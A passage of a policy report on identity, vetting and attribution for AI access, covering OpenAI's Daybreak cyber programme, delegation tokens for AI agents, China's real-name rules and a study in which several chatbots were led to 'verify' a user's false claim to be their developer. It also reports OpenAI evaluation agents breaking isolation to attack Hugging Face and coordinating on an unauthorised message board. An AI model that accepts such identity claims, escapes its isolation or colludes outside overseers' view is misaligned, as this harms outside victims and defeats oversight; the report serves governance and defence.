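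OpenAI may also ask what work an applicant intends to do. It weighs the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is a judgement of merit rather than identity.

The security key is a small device containing a secret that nobody can copy, so a thief would have to steal the device itself. When the user registers the key, it sends OpenAI a signed statement of its device model, so OpenAI can reject types that do not meet its standard. Organisations that use the API still send an ordinary API key with each request, and anyone who copies that key can use it. The list of permitted addresses for GPT-6 Cyber partly makes up for this, because a thief would also have to send requests from the customer's network.

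None of this stops an approved user from lending out the device or typing in a stranger's question. OpenAI forbids customers to resell access or pass on other people's requests, and relies on monitoring to detect violations. It also knows less about an organisation's staff than about an individual applicant, because it checks the business and lets the business decide which employees or programs may use the restricted models. If several employees share one project's API key, OpenAI can attribute a request to the project but may not be able to tell who made it.

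An API request for a Daybreak tier must name that tier. The name resembles the request credential that an earlier section proposed, since a Verifier reading transcripts could check for it on every answer to a restricted question. But anyone can type the name. It works only because OpenAI checks the request against its own list of approved projects, and the Verifier would have to trust that list.

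Permission to test a particular system is harder to establish. OpenAI allows customers to test only systems they own or are explicitly authorised to test, and it requires legal attestations from them. Its onboarding instructions include no step in which the target's owner confirms permission. A genuine security company could therefore pass every check and then attack a competitor, at least until OpenAI's monitoring or the victim detected the attack.

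### Logs, withdrawal and appeals

Ansari found in OpenAI's documentation that the company keeps API prompts and responses for 30 days by default so that it can investigate abuse. Some customers have an exemption called Zero Data Retention. Daybreak approval does not include this exemption, and an exempt project generally needs a further arrangement, called Private Safety Processing, to use GPT-6 Cyber. For accounts it considers high-risk, OpenAI refuses a wider range of requests and examines more of the surrounding conversation.

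An individual can lose Daybreak approval by turning off the required security settings or having no qualifying security key. After fixing the problem, they have to verify their identity again, and OpenAI may still refuse. Failed applicants can sometimes retry, but OpenAI says its support staff cannot override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. Retrying is a poor substitute for an appeal, in which someone reviews whether the first decision was right.

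Verification checks can go wrong. OpenAI discovered a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Blue accounts, and apologised. It asked the account owners to apply again but did not promise to restore their access. In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, one user reports losing approval this way after having it for more than a month. The second check found the user ineligible, and support staff said they could not restore the earlier result. The post gives only one side, and there may have been a good reason for the second decision, but the user had no way to find out.

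### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic has released one model under two names, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, with different safeguards. According to Ansari, customers must accept a special safety addendum for their project before using either through Google's cloud service. Google documents a logging period of 60 days for models under the addendum and 90 days for its standard abuse monitoring, which keeps prompts when software flags suspicious activity. The addendum also includes a procedure for revoking access. Customers who accept it agree to be monitored but provide no new evidence of their identity.

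Besides identity documents, Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to collect biometric data and proof of age in some cases. Anthropic can slow, suspend or end a customer's access if they break its usage policy. Ansari found no documented appeals process for these decisions.

OpenAI has also asked for identity documents outside cybersecurity. Developers can unlock some features of its ordinary platform by verifying their organisation with a government-issued identity document from a supported country. When OpenAI introduced this check, each document could verify only one organisation in any 90 days. One document could therefore verify about four organisations a year, so someone who wanted to verify 20 in that time would need about five documents. This makes it harder for an actor to get around a per-actor limit by opening extra accounts, but only for the features that require verification.

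### How Ansari rates identity controls

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari rated 20 ways of governing inference, including three identity controls on which these programmes depend: identifying accounts and tracing their requests, controlling who gets access, and limiting the rate of use. Ansari drew on academic papers and on documentation that four providers had published by 22 May 2026, before OpenAI introduced Blue and Red. Ansari graded each mechanism as currently deployable, near-term (two to three years away), in need of research (five to ten years) or speculative. Fifteen of the 20, including all three identity controls, were graded as currently deployable.

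"Currently deployable" means that at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology in a commercial product. Ansari calls this technology the "substrate" and stresses that the grade does not mean a complete system of governance exists. A provider with logins and request logs has the substrate for identifying accounts, even if its customers registered under false names. A provider can likewise have full access control without checking anyone's identity documents. OpenAI's ordinary usage tiers depend largely on how much a customer has paid, and $1,000 is enough to reach the highest. Ten such accounts would cost $10,000, which the buyer could presumably still spend on the service.

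Ansari separately assessed how well each mechanism works against opponents with low, medium and high capability. The opponent might be the model's developer, the company that deploys it, a user, or someone who trains it further. Only deployers and users are relevant to the three identity controls.

| Mechanism | Opponent | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
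| Account identity and request tracing | User | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate |
| | Deployer | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate |
| Access control | User | Adequate | Adequate | Partial |
| | Deployer | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate |
| Rate limits | User | Adequate | Partial | Partial |
| | Deployer | Adequate | Partial | Partial |

Most of the decline occurs because the controls depend on identity documents and on the deployer's honesty. A criminal group can obtain better forgeries than a teenager can, and a state's intelligence service can issue genuine documents in false names. A dishonest deployer operates the login system itself. Ansari's ratings may also somewhat overstate how well the controls work at present. Where providers offer different versions of a mechanism, Ansari generally rated the strongest one because a regulator could require it. Until a regulator does, an attacker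 can choose the provider with the weakest version.

Two of Ansari's ratings look too generous. The first is the adequate rating for access control against a user of medium capability, when account identification is rated only partial. Ansari defines access control as admitting "identified, authorised customers", so a fraudster who deceives the identity check will also get access. The second is the partial rating for rate limits against a highly capable deployer. Ansari reasons that even a state with its own servers must use a commercial platform to reach commercial scale, but a state that runs a model for its army may not need that scale, and nobody else would set its limits. The partial rating for rate limits against users is easier to accept, given Anthropic's report of 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

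Of the taxonomy's 20 mechanisms, 13 are adequate against users of low capability, six against medium and three against high. Two of the three count the tokens or reasoning that a request consumes, and the third signs the model's reasoning and its calls to other software. None of them establishes who the user is. No mechanism is adequate against a highly capable deployer. Ansari therefore treats the three identity controls as primary tools for domestic regulation but only as supporting ones for agreements between states.

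### What outsiders can check

Suppose a provider announces that only vetted users accessed its most dangerous model last month. A researcher with an ordinary account can test part of this claim by sending advanced requests and seeing whether the provider blocks them. If it does, the test shows only that one unvetted account lacked access. Finding a single unvetted account with access would refute the claim, but failing to find one would not prove it.

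Government evaluators get deeper access. VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders* mentions evaluations of cyber capabilities and safeguards involving the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Such evaluations can establish what a model will do for someone with a given level of access and how easily its safeguards fail, but finding out who else has that access requires examining customer records. Anthropic publishes several general security certifications, including SOC 2 and ISO 27001, but these cover how a company manages security and data, not whether each user of a particular model deserved approval.

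To test the claim, an auditor would need a complete list of the accounts that had used the restricted model. The auditor could check the list against the approvals, then re-examine a random sample of customer files. If 2 per cent of the files contained false documents, a sample of 150 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. But the provider has already accepted these documents as genuine, and the auditor might miss them too. If the auditor recognised only one false file in five, the chance of catching any would fall to about 45 per cent. A more direct test would be to submit applications under invented identities, with the provider's agreement, and count how many succeeded.

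The provider also supplies the list, so it could leave out a customer it wanted to hide. The auditor could compare the list with the model's total usage, but a provider that falsified the list might falsify the usage figures too. An auditor who visited once a year would also find only the last 30 days of OpenAI's ordinary prompt logs, and perhaps none from customers with Zero Data Retention. A separate record of which account used which model, without the prompts, would be enough to check the approvals and would reveal much less about the customers' work.

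OpenAI's verification fault shows why outside checks would be useful. The company found the fault, corrected it and told the users concerned, as a responsible provider should. But its public guide does not say how many accounts were affected or whether the fault let in anyone who should have failed verification. An independent auditor could have established both without publishing names.

### The case for giving defenders early access

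Defenders often need to do what attackers do, because the surest way to show that a flaw is dangerous is to exploit it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading AI models have often refused requests from many defenders. OpenAI argues that defenders have little time because attackers will increasingly use AI too, and that defenders should have good tools first.

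There is some evidence that the tools work. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two unknown flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and Google fixed the high-severity vulnerability they reported. OpenAI also says it found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could let an attacker gain extra privileges. OpenAI made these discoveries itself, so they are evidence of the model's abilities but not of outside customers' results, for which it offers mainly testimonials. The chief technology officer of SpecterOps, a security company with early access, said the model took less than a day to do work that earlier models had failed to do over several weeks of occasional attempts.

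Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and fixing 400 is a lot of work for an operating system's maintainers. If they need months, a head start of a few weeks will not be enough. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to favour these programmes, since Fortune reports that it sees sales to defenders as a critical revenue stream. This does not make the argument wrong, but OpenAI both decides which defenders to trust and earns money from those it approves. It says that buying its products does not guarantee approval.

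### Who gets left out

Private companies are deciding who may use tools that could affect everyone's security. OpenAI says it uses "objective criteria and methods", including strong identity checks, to make advanced capabilities available to legitimate users of all sizes, as summarised in Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. That principle is better than selecting partners by hand, but it is hard to reconcile with a process in which rejected applicants cannot learn the reason. Applicants also cannot easily predict how a company will judge their ability to strengthen the security "ecosystem". Publishing detailed reasons would help fraudsters prepare better applications, but a provider could tell an applicant whether the problem was a document, a location or the proposed work.

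Independent and foreign researchers are the most likely to lose out. An independent researcher cannot apply for Red, however good their record, and needs a paid plan and a security key even for Blue. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions. Individuals face tighter restrictions because a business has directors, premises and a reputation that a provider can investigate, and has more to lose if an employee misuses the model. But some of the people who find important flaws work alone, and much of the world's software depends on volunteers.

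To reduce the financial barrier, OpenAI committed $10 million in API credits to defensive work in February. Nonprofit organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and maintainers of open-source software can request subsidised access through the form in OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*. Credits help volunteers who cannot afford the service, but not people whose country or identity document OpenAI does not accept. An independent body could hear appeals, or a university or professional association could vouch for researchers whom the provider cannot check itself. Either would reduce the company's control over who gets access, though an association that checks carelessly could become the easiest route for people who should be refused.

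The ban on passing access to customers closes the route that resellers of AI access use to hide their users, but it has a similar drawback. A small hospital or shop without security staff depends on outside firms for protection. OpenAI has a separate partner programme for firms that want to build Daybreak into services for customers, so the hospital benefits only if its supplier is admitted.

### Models that anyone can download

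Every control described so far requires users to send their requests to a provider. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can copy them and run the model on their own machine. The user then needs no account, and no provider can check documents, enforce limits or keep logs. Ansari notes that when a model runs on a consumer's computer, there is no shared system to monitor, and limits the ratings to commercial providers partly for this reason.

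A developer could ask for identification before allowing a download, but the first person to pass the check could share copies with everyone else. Training a model to refuse harmful requests also offers weak protection, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals through further training. A provider that hosts a modified model can still apply separate filters, limit accounts and suspend customers, but these controls are lost when users run the model on their own machines.

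OpenAI acknowledged the problem when it launched its programme in February. It predicted that many models with strong cyber abilities, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available, and argued that this was a reason to help defenders first. The argument is reasonable, but it also means that restricted access can only delay attackers from getting an ability. The length of the delay depends on how far the best downloadable models lag behind the restricted ones. An attacker who can do the job with a free downloadable model has no reason to apply for Daybreak, and a defender who fails the identity check can use the same model and may be no worse off than before.

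Running a large open-weight model still takes powerful chips, which many users would have to rent. Ansari therefore turns to hardware controls where inference controls fail. A cloud company could identify the customer who rents the chips, but the schemes described in the section on cloud customers mostly require thorough checks only above thresholds set for very large training runs. Someone who rents eight chips for a weekend to run a downloaded model would fall far below those thresholds, and someone who owns the chips would not appear in rental records.

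## AI agents that act on someone's behalf

A provider may know who its customer is but not who wanted a particular request, because software often decides what to send. An AI agent is a program that works through a task by repeatedly consulting a language model and using tools such as a web browser or a database. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent gives the model the user's instruction and other context, then uses the model's reply to help choose a tool. The agent calls the tool, adds the result to the context and consults the model again, until it has finished. One sentence from a user can therefore lead to many requests that the user never sees.

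### How agents lengthen the chain

Suppose a manager asks an agent for a report on the company's suppliers. The agent starts a second agent to collect payment figures and a third to search the web. All three call a model at an outside provider, using the single API key that the company has for all its software. The provider can attribute every call to the company's account, but it cannot tell which agent made a call, whether the manager or a colleague gave the instruction, or whether anyone wanted the agent to take that step.

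Kasselman and colleagues call fixed API keys an "antipattern", a common practice that engineers should avoid. Such a key is easy to misuse once stolen, carries no information about identity, usually stays valid for a long time and is awkward to replace. They also require that the language model never has access to the agent's credentials. Otherwise an attacker could trick the model into revealing them by hiding an instruction in a web page that the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection.

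An investigator tracing an ordinary customer's request has to connect one credential to one request. When agents are involved, the investigator has to follow the authority from the user through each agent to the one that sent the request. If the agents share a key, the investigator can't use it to trace any of these steps.

### Three tokens

South and colleagues propose recording the steps with two systems that many websites already use. OAuth 2.0 lets a user permit one service to use data held by another, such as when an online calendar reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. The permission can continue while the user is offline. OpenID Connect adds a login. A company such as Google, acting as the OpenID Provider, authenticates the user and issues a signed token with information about them. South and colleagues extend this to agents in four steps.

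1. The user logs in to the OpenID Provider and receives an ID token, the same kind as in an everyday login.
2. The user registers the agent with the provider. The company that supplies the agent could do this in the background. The agent gets its own ID token, which contains a unique identifier and perhaps a description of what the agent can and cannot do.
3. The user signs a delegation token, which authorises this agent to act for this user. It refers to the other two tokens, for example by a hash (a short string computed from the data), so that nobody can transfer the permission to another agent. It can also contain the limits of the permission, known as its scope, an expiry time, and an address where services can check whether the user has revoked it.
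4. The agent presents the tokens to a service, which checks the signatures and references, and then whether the request is within the scope.

The service now has evidence that it is dealing with an AI agent, that a particular user sent it, and that the user allowed this action. But the evidence about the user is only as reliable as the user's registration. Someone with 20 email accounts could give each one its own agents, and every delegation token would be valid. The tokens are more useful when one account runs 50 agents, because a provider can count all their requests toward a single user.

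A short expiry time limits what a thief can do with a stolen token. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) recommends one to ten minutes for tokens that pass between agents. The criminals in Anthropic's September report used one company's stolen key for about three weeks. Someone who takes over the agent itself is harder to stop, because the agent can renew its tokens until somebody withdraws its authority.

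Revocation works only if services find out about it. A service that checks with the OpenID Provider before every action finds out at once, but the provider also learns what the agent is doing and where. South and colleagues warn that providers could use this to build detailed profiles of users. A service that checks less often protects privacy better but may accept a revoked token until it expires. South and colleagues also consider verifiable credentials, which are signed claims that an agent can present without involving a central provider. These reduce tracking, but developers would have to do more work to make renewal and revocation reliable at scale.

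### Setting the scope

A user can limit which tasks an agent performs, such as drafting a financial report, or which resources it can use, such as a folder or database. Ordinary software can reliably enforce resource limits because it only has to check whether a resource is on the permitted list. Task limits are easier for people to write, but a model may misinterpret them, and an attacker may manipulate it into ignoring them. South and colleagues therefore recommend relying mainly on resource limits.

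Few users want to write formal access rules. In one of South and colleagues' examples, the user writes that the agent may work in the folders about "projectAlpha" but not in the financial ones. A language model turns this into formal rules. The user reviews them before they take effect, but can easily miss one wrong line among hundreds. Asking for approval before each sensitive action avoids long lists of rules, but people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading them.

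### A sub-agent asks for too much

South and colleagues also describe a project-management agent that needs figures from an accounting agent. The user asks for financial data in plain English, and the project agent forwards the request with a description of what the user has authorised. The accounting agent replies with a precise version of the permission, limited to read-only access to the total amount and vendor name columns of a dataset called "transactions2025". The user or the project agent approves this version, and the system logs it.

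Suppose the accounting agent receives a delegation token with this scope, finds two vendors with almost the same name, and queries the database for their bank account numbers to tell them apart. The database makes the following checks.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Is the signature on the delegation token genuine? | Yes |
| Do its references match the ID tokens of the user and the agent? | Yes |
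| Is the token still valid? | Yes, it expires at 10.10 and the request arrives at 10.04 |
| Has the user revoked it? | No |
| Does the request only read data? | Yes |
| Does the scope include bank account numbers? | No |

The database refuses the request and records which agent made it and for whom. The project agent cannot solve the problem by widening the permission, because the user never gave it access to bank details either. Someone has to ask the user. Kasselman and colleagues want the answer to go through the authorisation server, the system that issues the tokens. It could send a notification to the user's phone. They do not accept a click in the agent's own window as sufficient, which is sensible because an agent that has gone wrong could misreport what the user clicked.

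The refusal depends on the last check in the table. If the accounting agent instead logged in with its own key, which might well give access to the whole payments system, the database would return the account numbers. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because it uses its own broad permissions on behalf of someone who has fewer. South and colleagues concede that the limits they propose can fail when an outside service does not enforce them.

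Even perfect enforcement would not catch every misuse. If the user had also allowed the accounting agent to send email, it could read the permitted totals and send them to a competitor without exceeding its scope.

### Identifiers for agents

A delegation token has to name a particular agent, so agents need identifiers. Chan and colleagues proposed these in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), and South and colleagues, who include Alan Chan, build on the idea. Each instance of an AI system would have its own identifier, so two copies of the same model working for different customers would have different ones.

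The two proposals have different uses. An identifier can be linked to information about the agent, which helps others decide how to deal with it. South and colleagues imagine an agent that can read only text and helps a doctor through an online portal. The portal has no information about this limitation and gives the agent a patient's full record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent ignores the video, and the doctor overlooks the agent's standard warning that it did not use all the information. A description linked to the agent's identifier could have prompted the portal to ask for a human review, whichever doctor the agent was helping.

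To attribute a request to an actor, an investigator also needs to know who sent the agent. The agent's identifier might lead only to the company that runs the agent. The user's signature on a delegation token lets the investigator trace the request at least as far as the user's account.

Kasselman and colleagues add that an agent must be able to prove cryptographically that it controls its identifier, since anyone can copy a name, and that the identifier should stay the same for the agent's lifetime. The problem of multiple accounts remains, because an operator whose agent loses access can start another agent with a new identifier, probably more easily than it could open a new account. A service that wants to exclude the operator therefore has to block the person or organisation running the agents.

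### The state of the standards

A token is useful only if the services that receive it can check it. Three bodies are doing much of the work on common rules: the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the OpenID Foundation, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet.

NIST's work on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents is at an early stage. In February 2026 it published a concept paper on the subject, which imposes no requirements. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses.

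The OpenID Foundation has mainly contributed specifications that suit AI agents, though they were not written for them. Besides OpenID Connect, Kasselman and colleagues use the Foundation's Shared Signals Framework and its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, which let one service warn others that a user's session has ended or an account has become risky. A service that subscribed to these warnings could stop a revoked agent without checking every request with the OpenID Provider.

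Most proposals specific to agents are IETF Internet-Drafts, working documents that lapse after six months unless updated or replaced. A draft by individuals carries no endorsement from the IETF. The proposal by Kasselman and colleagues, whose employers include Amazon Web Services, Okta and OpenAI, has advanced furthest. An IETF working group on software identity adopted it and replaced it with a draft of its own. The group will develop that text but has not yet agreed on a standard.

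One individual draft at the IETF proposes recording delegation across several agents and obtaining the user's explicit consent where a policy or regulation requires it. Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues (2026) go further in *Cryptographically Verifiable Inference Chain for AI Agent Computational Provenance*, trying to connect the delegation to the computation itself.

| Document | Subject | Standing |
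|---|---|---|
| NIST concept paper | Identity and authorisation for software and AI agents | Published February 2026; not a standard |
| OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0 | Warnings about sessions and accounts | Final specification |
| OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange | Exchanging one token for another | Published IETF standard, January 2020 |
| Kasselman and colleagues | How to apply existing standards to agents | Adopted by an IETF working group and replaced by the group's own draft |
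| Prasad and colleagues | Preserving the path of delegation | Individual draft, April 2026; stated expiry 27 October 2026 |
| Krishnan and colleagues | Linking delegation, content and computation | Individual draft, March 2026; stated expiry 19 September 2026 |

The IETF has not settled the scope of its work on agents. At a July 2026 session, participants strongly supported creating a working group on how agents communicate but did not support the scope the organisers had drafted, according to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*.

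### Who, what and how

When one agent calls another, it can exchange its token for a new one that suits the next step. The OAuth standard for these exchanges allows the new token to list the earlier agents, but Prasad and colleagues point out that services may use the list only for information, not to decide whether to grant access. The standard also does not define how to preserve and check the list over several exchanges, and the draft by Prasad and colleagues is meant to fill this gap. Krishnan and colleagues combine the resulting record with two others.

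| Chain | Question | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Actor chain | Who delegated to whom? | In the token |
| Intent chain | What did the agents produce, and how did it change along the way? | In an outside log, with a single summarising hash in the token |
| Inference chain | How did a model compute the output? | In an outside log, with a single summarising hash in the token |

The sample token identifies the user as "user-alice", records that a human started the session, and lists two agents, an orchestrator and an analyst. The inference chain refers to signed statements from the hardware or to zero-knowledge proofs. Each entry names the agent and contains a hash of the output, which must match an entry in the intent chain. An auditor could therefore trace a verified computation back through the agents to the user, a connection that verification proposals usually leave out.

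But the connection ends at a name supplied by the authorisation server. A state that controlled the server could falsify that name as easily as any other customer record. Prasad and colleagues offer simpler versions of their scheme that rely on the server not to collude with the agents. They also offer stronger versions in which each agent signs its own step, so that the signatures would reveal whether the server had altered the path afterwards. The signatures would help much less if one organisation ran both the server and the agents, because it could produce them all itself.

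The assumptions about hardware also suit companies better than rival states. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that someone with physical access might attack a chip, but they consider this outside the typical threat. That is reasonable for a company renting a server from a reputable cloud provider, but not for a state verifying computations in a rival's data centre, where the rival has physical access to every chip. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this problem. In March 2026 the draft put their practical limit at about 100 million parameters, but FlashProve, described earlier, has since handled a model with 400 billion.

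An orchestrator can start many agents in parallel, and each may hold a valid token. Prasad and colleagues state that a token proves one path of delegation but does not rule out others. To find any others, an auditor would need the authorisation server's records. Their scheme gives every branch of a task the same identifier, which would help an auditor add up the computation. But a user who started the same work as ten separate tasks would get ten identifiers, so the auditor would also need to know that the same user started them all.

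### When a model judges who is asking

A user may claim to be an administrator, a security tester or the model's developer, and the model has to respond with only the conversation as evidence. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026) tests whether models that reject such a claim can be led to accept it.

The researchers used ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen3.7-Plus and Mistral Medium 3.5 through their normal chat interfaces, and ran Llama 3.2, a small older model, on their own computer. They told each model that they had helped develop it and asked whether it could verify this. They then asked it to write ten questions that would distinguish a developer from an ordinary user. They answered with publicly documented facts about the model's family and detailed engineering explanations, all prepared without using the model under test. Finally, the model had to classify the claim as verified,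 not verified or impossible to verify. The researchers never supplied a password, a staff record or any other credential.

| Model | First response to the claim | Wrote a test? | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Rejected | Yes | Cannot verify |
| Claude | Rejected | Refused | Cannot verify |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Rejected | Yes | Verified |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Rejected | Yes | Verified |
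| Llama 3.2 | Rejected | Yes | Accepted the claim in its own words |

All five models rejected the user's claim of identity when it came without evidence, but three accepted it after setting the user a test and marking the answers themselves. Qwen welcomed the user as a member of its original team and offered to help with the code. ChatGPT also marked the answers, but said they could show only what the user knew, not who the user was. Claude said it had no authoritative answers to compare the user's answers with.

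The experiment is small. Abbas and Xu don't report how many times they repeated each conversation, so we can't use the result of three out of five to estimate how often models make this mistake. They also tested only one claimed role, and the conversation with Llama was longer than the others. But a single successful attack shows that the procedure is unsafe, because an attacker can choose the model and try again.

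The false identity was not shown to give the user any new powers. Qwen and Mistral both output statements that the verdict changed neither their safety rules nor their access to tools. These statements are weaker evidence than a refusal would be, because a model's description of its own behaviour may be wrong. Llama's output, for example, included a claim that it could see the settings and infrastructure it was running on, but some of its description contradicted the researchers' set-up. Llama still refused direct requests for passwords, server names and similar secrets.

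The danger arises when other software relies on the verdict. An agent might summarise the conversation in its memory as "role=developer, status=verified", and later treat that summary as fact when deciding whether to use a sensitive tool. Abbas and Xu did not observe this, but it would be an easy mistake for an agent's designer to make.

Better questions would not turn the test into authentication. The model writes the questions, decides what counts as a good answer and marks the result, so the test includes no independent evidence. A correct answer also doesn't identify the user, who may have read it in a manual, received it from a colleague or copied it from another model. A password can be stolen too, but a password system compares each entry with a record made when the account was opened, and the model has no such record. Abbas and Xu conclude that identity must come from a separate security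 system, and that nothing a model writes should be able to change it. OpenAI's cyber programme follows the same principle by checking applicants' documents instead of asking its model whether they sound like defenders.

### The Hugging Face breach as a problem of attribution

An attack in July 2026 illustrates how much AI agents' credentials might reveal. Agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were the likely source. The dates do not show how much sooner OpenAI would have found this with better credentials.

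Hugging Face would probably have learned little from credentials. A legitimate agent has a reason to present its delegation token, but an intruder can omit it or use a stolen credential. Hugging Face could have refused visitors without a token, but that would not have identified them, and a break-in bypasses the usual checks. OpenAI could have had a separate system sign all traffic leaving its network, whether or not the agents cooperated. That would have worked only for traffic that passed through the system, and these agents were already supposed to be isolated.

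They would have been more useful inside OpenAI. An agent that evades the controls on its network connection still has to call a model, and OpenAI's servers can record which agent made each call. Kasselman and colleagues require audit logs to include the agent's identifier, the user or system it acts for, the tool it wanted to use, the decision on its request and the time. With such logs and the times of the attack, investigators could have searched for agents that were active then and had tried to reach Hugging Face.

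Individual identifiers, unlike a single shared key, could also have separated the agents that took part in the attack from those that did not. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack.

METR also found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. Delegation tokens would not have recorded how the agents influenced each other there, because a token documents authority that one party formally passes to another. An agent that follows a suggestion on the board receives no new token. The actor chain might have listed 700 agents started by the same evaluation, with no sign that any of them had recruited the others, so investigators would have had to read the messages to discover any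 recruitment.

### When an agent exceeds its instructions

If OpenAI's agents had carried delegation tokens, the tokens would presumably have identified the person or team that started the evaluation. That would have correctly shown whose computation it was, but if nobody at OpenAI had asked for an attack on Hugging Face, it would have been misleading about who wanted one.

The scope of an agent's token can help investigators tell whether the operator intended an attack or the agent exceeded its authority. If the token covered only a test environment, an attack on an outside company would clearly have exceeded the agent's formal authority. But a state that wanted to attack a rival could give its agents a harmless written scope, fail to enforce it, and blame the software afterwards. Investigators would therefore need other evidence of the operator's intent, such as the prompts, the agents'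 configuration, and what the operator did once it noticed the attack.

Problems can arise even when an agent stays within its scope, for example when an accounting agent emails a competitor figures it is allowed to read. The log would record two authorised actions by a known agent for a known user, but not whether the user had asked for the email, the model had misunderstood, or a stranger had planted the instruction in a document. A record of the prompts might reveal this, but keeping one is much more intrusive than keeping a list of permissions.

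Courts already deal with human agents who exceed their authority. South and colleagues explain the doctrine of apparent authority, under which an agent's actions can bind a company if an outsider could reasonably believe the company had allowed them. They also discuss a case in which Air Canada argued it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The judge treated the chatbot as part of the airline's infrastructure and held the airline responsible. A delegation token would make an agent's limits visible, so a shop that accepted an order above the stated spending limit could hardly claim to have been misled.

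This reasoning suits purchases and contracts, but it is less help to the victim of a break-in, who never believed that the agent had permission. Lawmakers could instead make whoever operates an agent liable for the damage it does, regardless of its instructions. An investigator would then have to identify the operator, but would not have to prove who, if anyone, had wanted the attack.

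## Real-name registration and anonymous credentials

An investigator has to find an agent's operator before holding them liable. China makes this easier by requiring many online services to register users under their real names. Cryptographers have worked on an alternative that lets users prove, without revealing who they are, that they are entitled to a service and have not exceeded their share of it.

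### Identity duties in China's AI rules

China regulates chatbots partly through its rules on "deep synthesis", which took effect in January 2023. The term covers software that generates or edits text, images, audio or video, including question-and-answer dialogue. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has an English translation of the rules, *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022). Article 9 requires providers to verify users' real identities, for example through a mobile phone number, an identity card number, a company's registration code or the state's online identity service. Providers may not let unverified users publish content.

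Article 9 of the draft rules on generative AI that followed, in AGORA's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, would also have required users to supply real identity information. The final version, in force since August 2023, omits this requirement, according to the Library of Congress' *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized* (2023). People still could not use Chinese chatbots anonymously, because the deep synthesis rules continued to apply. Davis Wright Tremaine's *China Issues Generative AI Regulations* (2023) adds that providers might also have to verify identities under the Cybersecurity Law.

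China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, also require user identification, according to Digital Policy Alert's *User identification requirement in interim measures*. Digital Policy Alert's *China* reports that in January 2026 the Ministry of Public Security opened a consultation on a cybercrime law that would require people opening mobile or internet services to provide authentic identity information.

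A name helps an investigator only if there is also a record of what the person did. Deep synthesis providers must review what users type, keep network logs, report illegal content and give regulators data during inspections. The generative AI rules forbid providers from collecting unnecessary personal information or unlawfully retaining inputs that can identify a user, but keeping logs that another law requires is not unlawful.

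### The national network identity service

Until 2025 each Chinese platform collected identity details itself. The Ministry of Public Security's *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025), Measures in force since 15 July 2025, offers a central alternative. Anyone with a valid identity document can apply for a "web number", a string of letters and digits that corresponds to their identity without showing it, and a "web certificate" that carries the number. Users register in the ministry's app with their identity card and a face scan, according to ARTICLE 19 (2025), a free-expression organisation that analysed the draft with the Network of Chinese Human Rights Defenders.

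A user who must prove their identity to a platform can then present the number or certificate, and the state service checks it. Normally the platform receives only the result. If a law requires the platform to keep identity details, the service may supply the minimum necessary with the user's consent. The platform may not demand identity details in readable form from someone who has already passed the check, unless another law provides for it or the user agrees.

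Using the service is voluntary, and platforms must give equal treatment to people who prove their identity another way. But where the law requires a real name, a user who declines the web number still has to give the platform her name.

A platform that received only a "verified" result could not enforce a limit on each person, because one person could open ten accounts and pass the check ten times. The platform would also need a stable label, such as the web number itself, to recognise a returning user. The Measures do not specify whether two platforms would receive the same label for the same person. If both received the same label, they could match their records without knowing the person's name.

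The state service can link the number to a name. Because platforms check users' identities through it, the service can also record which platforms ask about a user and when. It does not need to see what she types into a chatbot, but police who found a suspicious conversation in a platform's logs could ask the service whose account it was, provided the platform had kept a reference to the identity check.

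The Measures let the service collect only the data that authentication requires. It needs the person's consent to use the data for another purpose or share it, but other laws can override this requirement. It also need not tell people about its use of their data where the law requires secrecy. The Ministry of Public Security and the Cyberspace Administration would punish breaches, although the ministry developed the app.

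### What officials claim and critics object

In an article republished in Hangzhou Net's *《国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法》实施一周年* (2026), the ministry's cybersecurity bureau reports that 40 million people had enrolled by July 2026. The service had carried out 280 million identity checks and connected to more than 530 apps and websites. The bureau claims that platforms no longer obtain the real identities of people who use the service. It also says the service helps to remedy the problem of accounts registered in one person's name but controlled by someone else. Any per-person limit would face the same problem.

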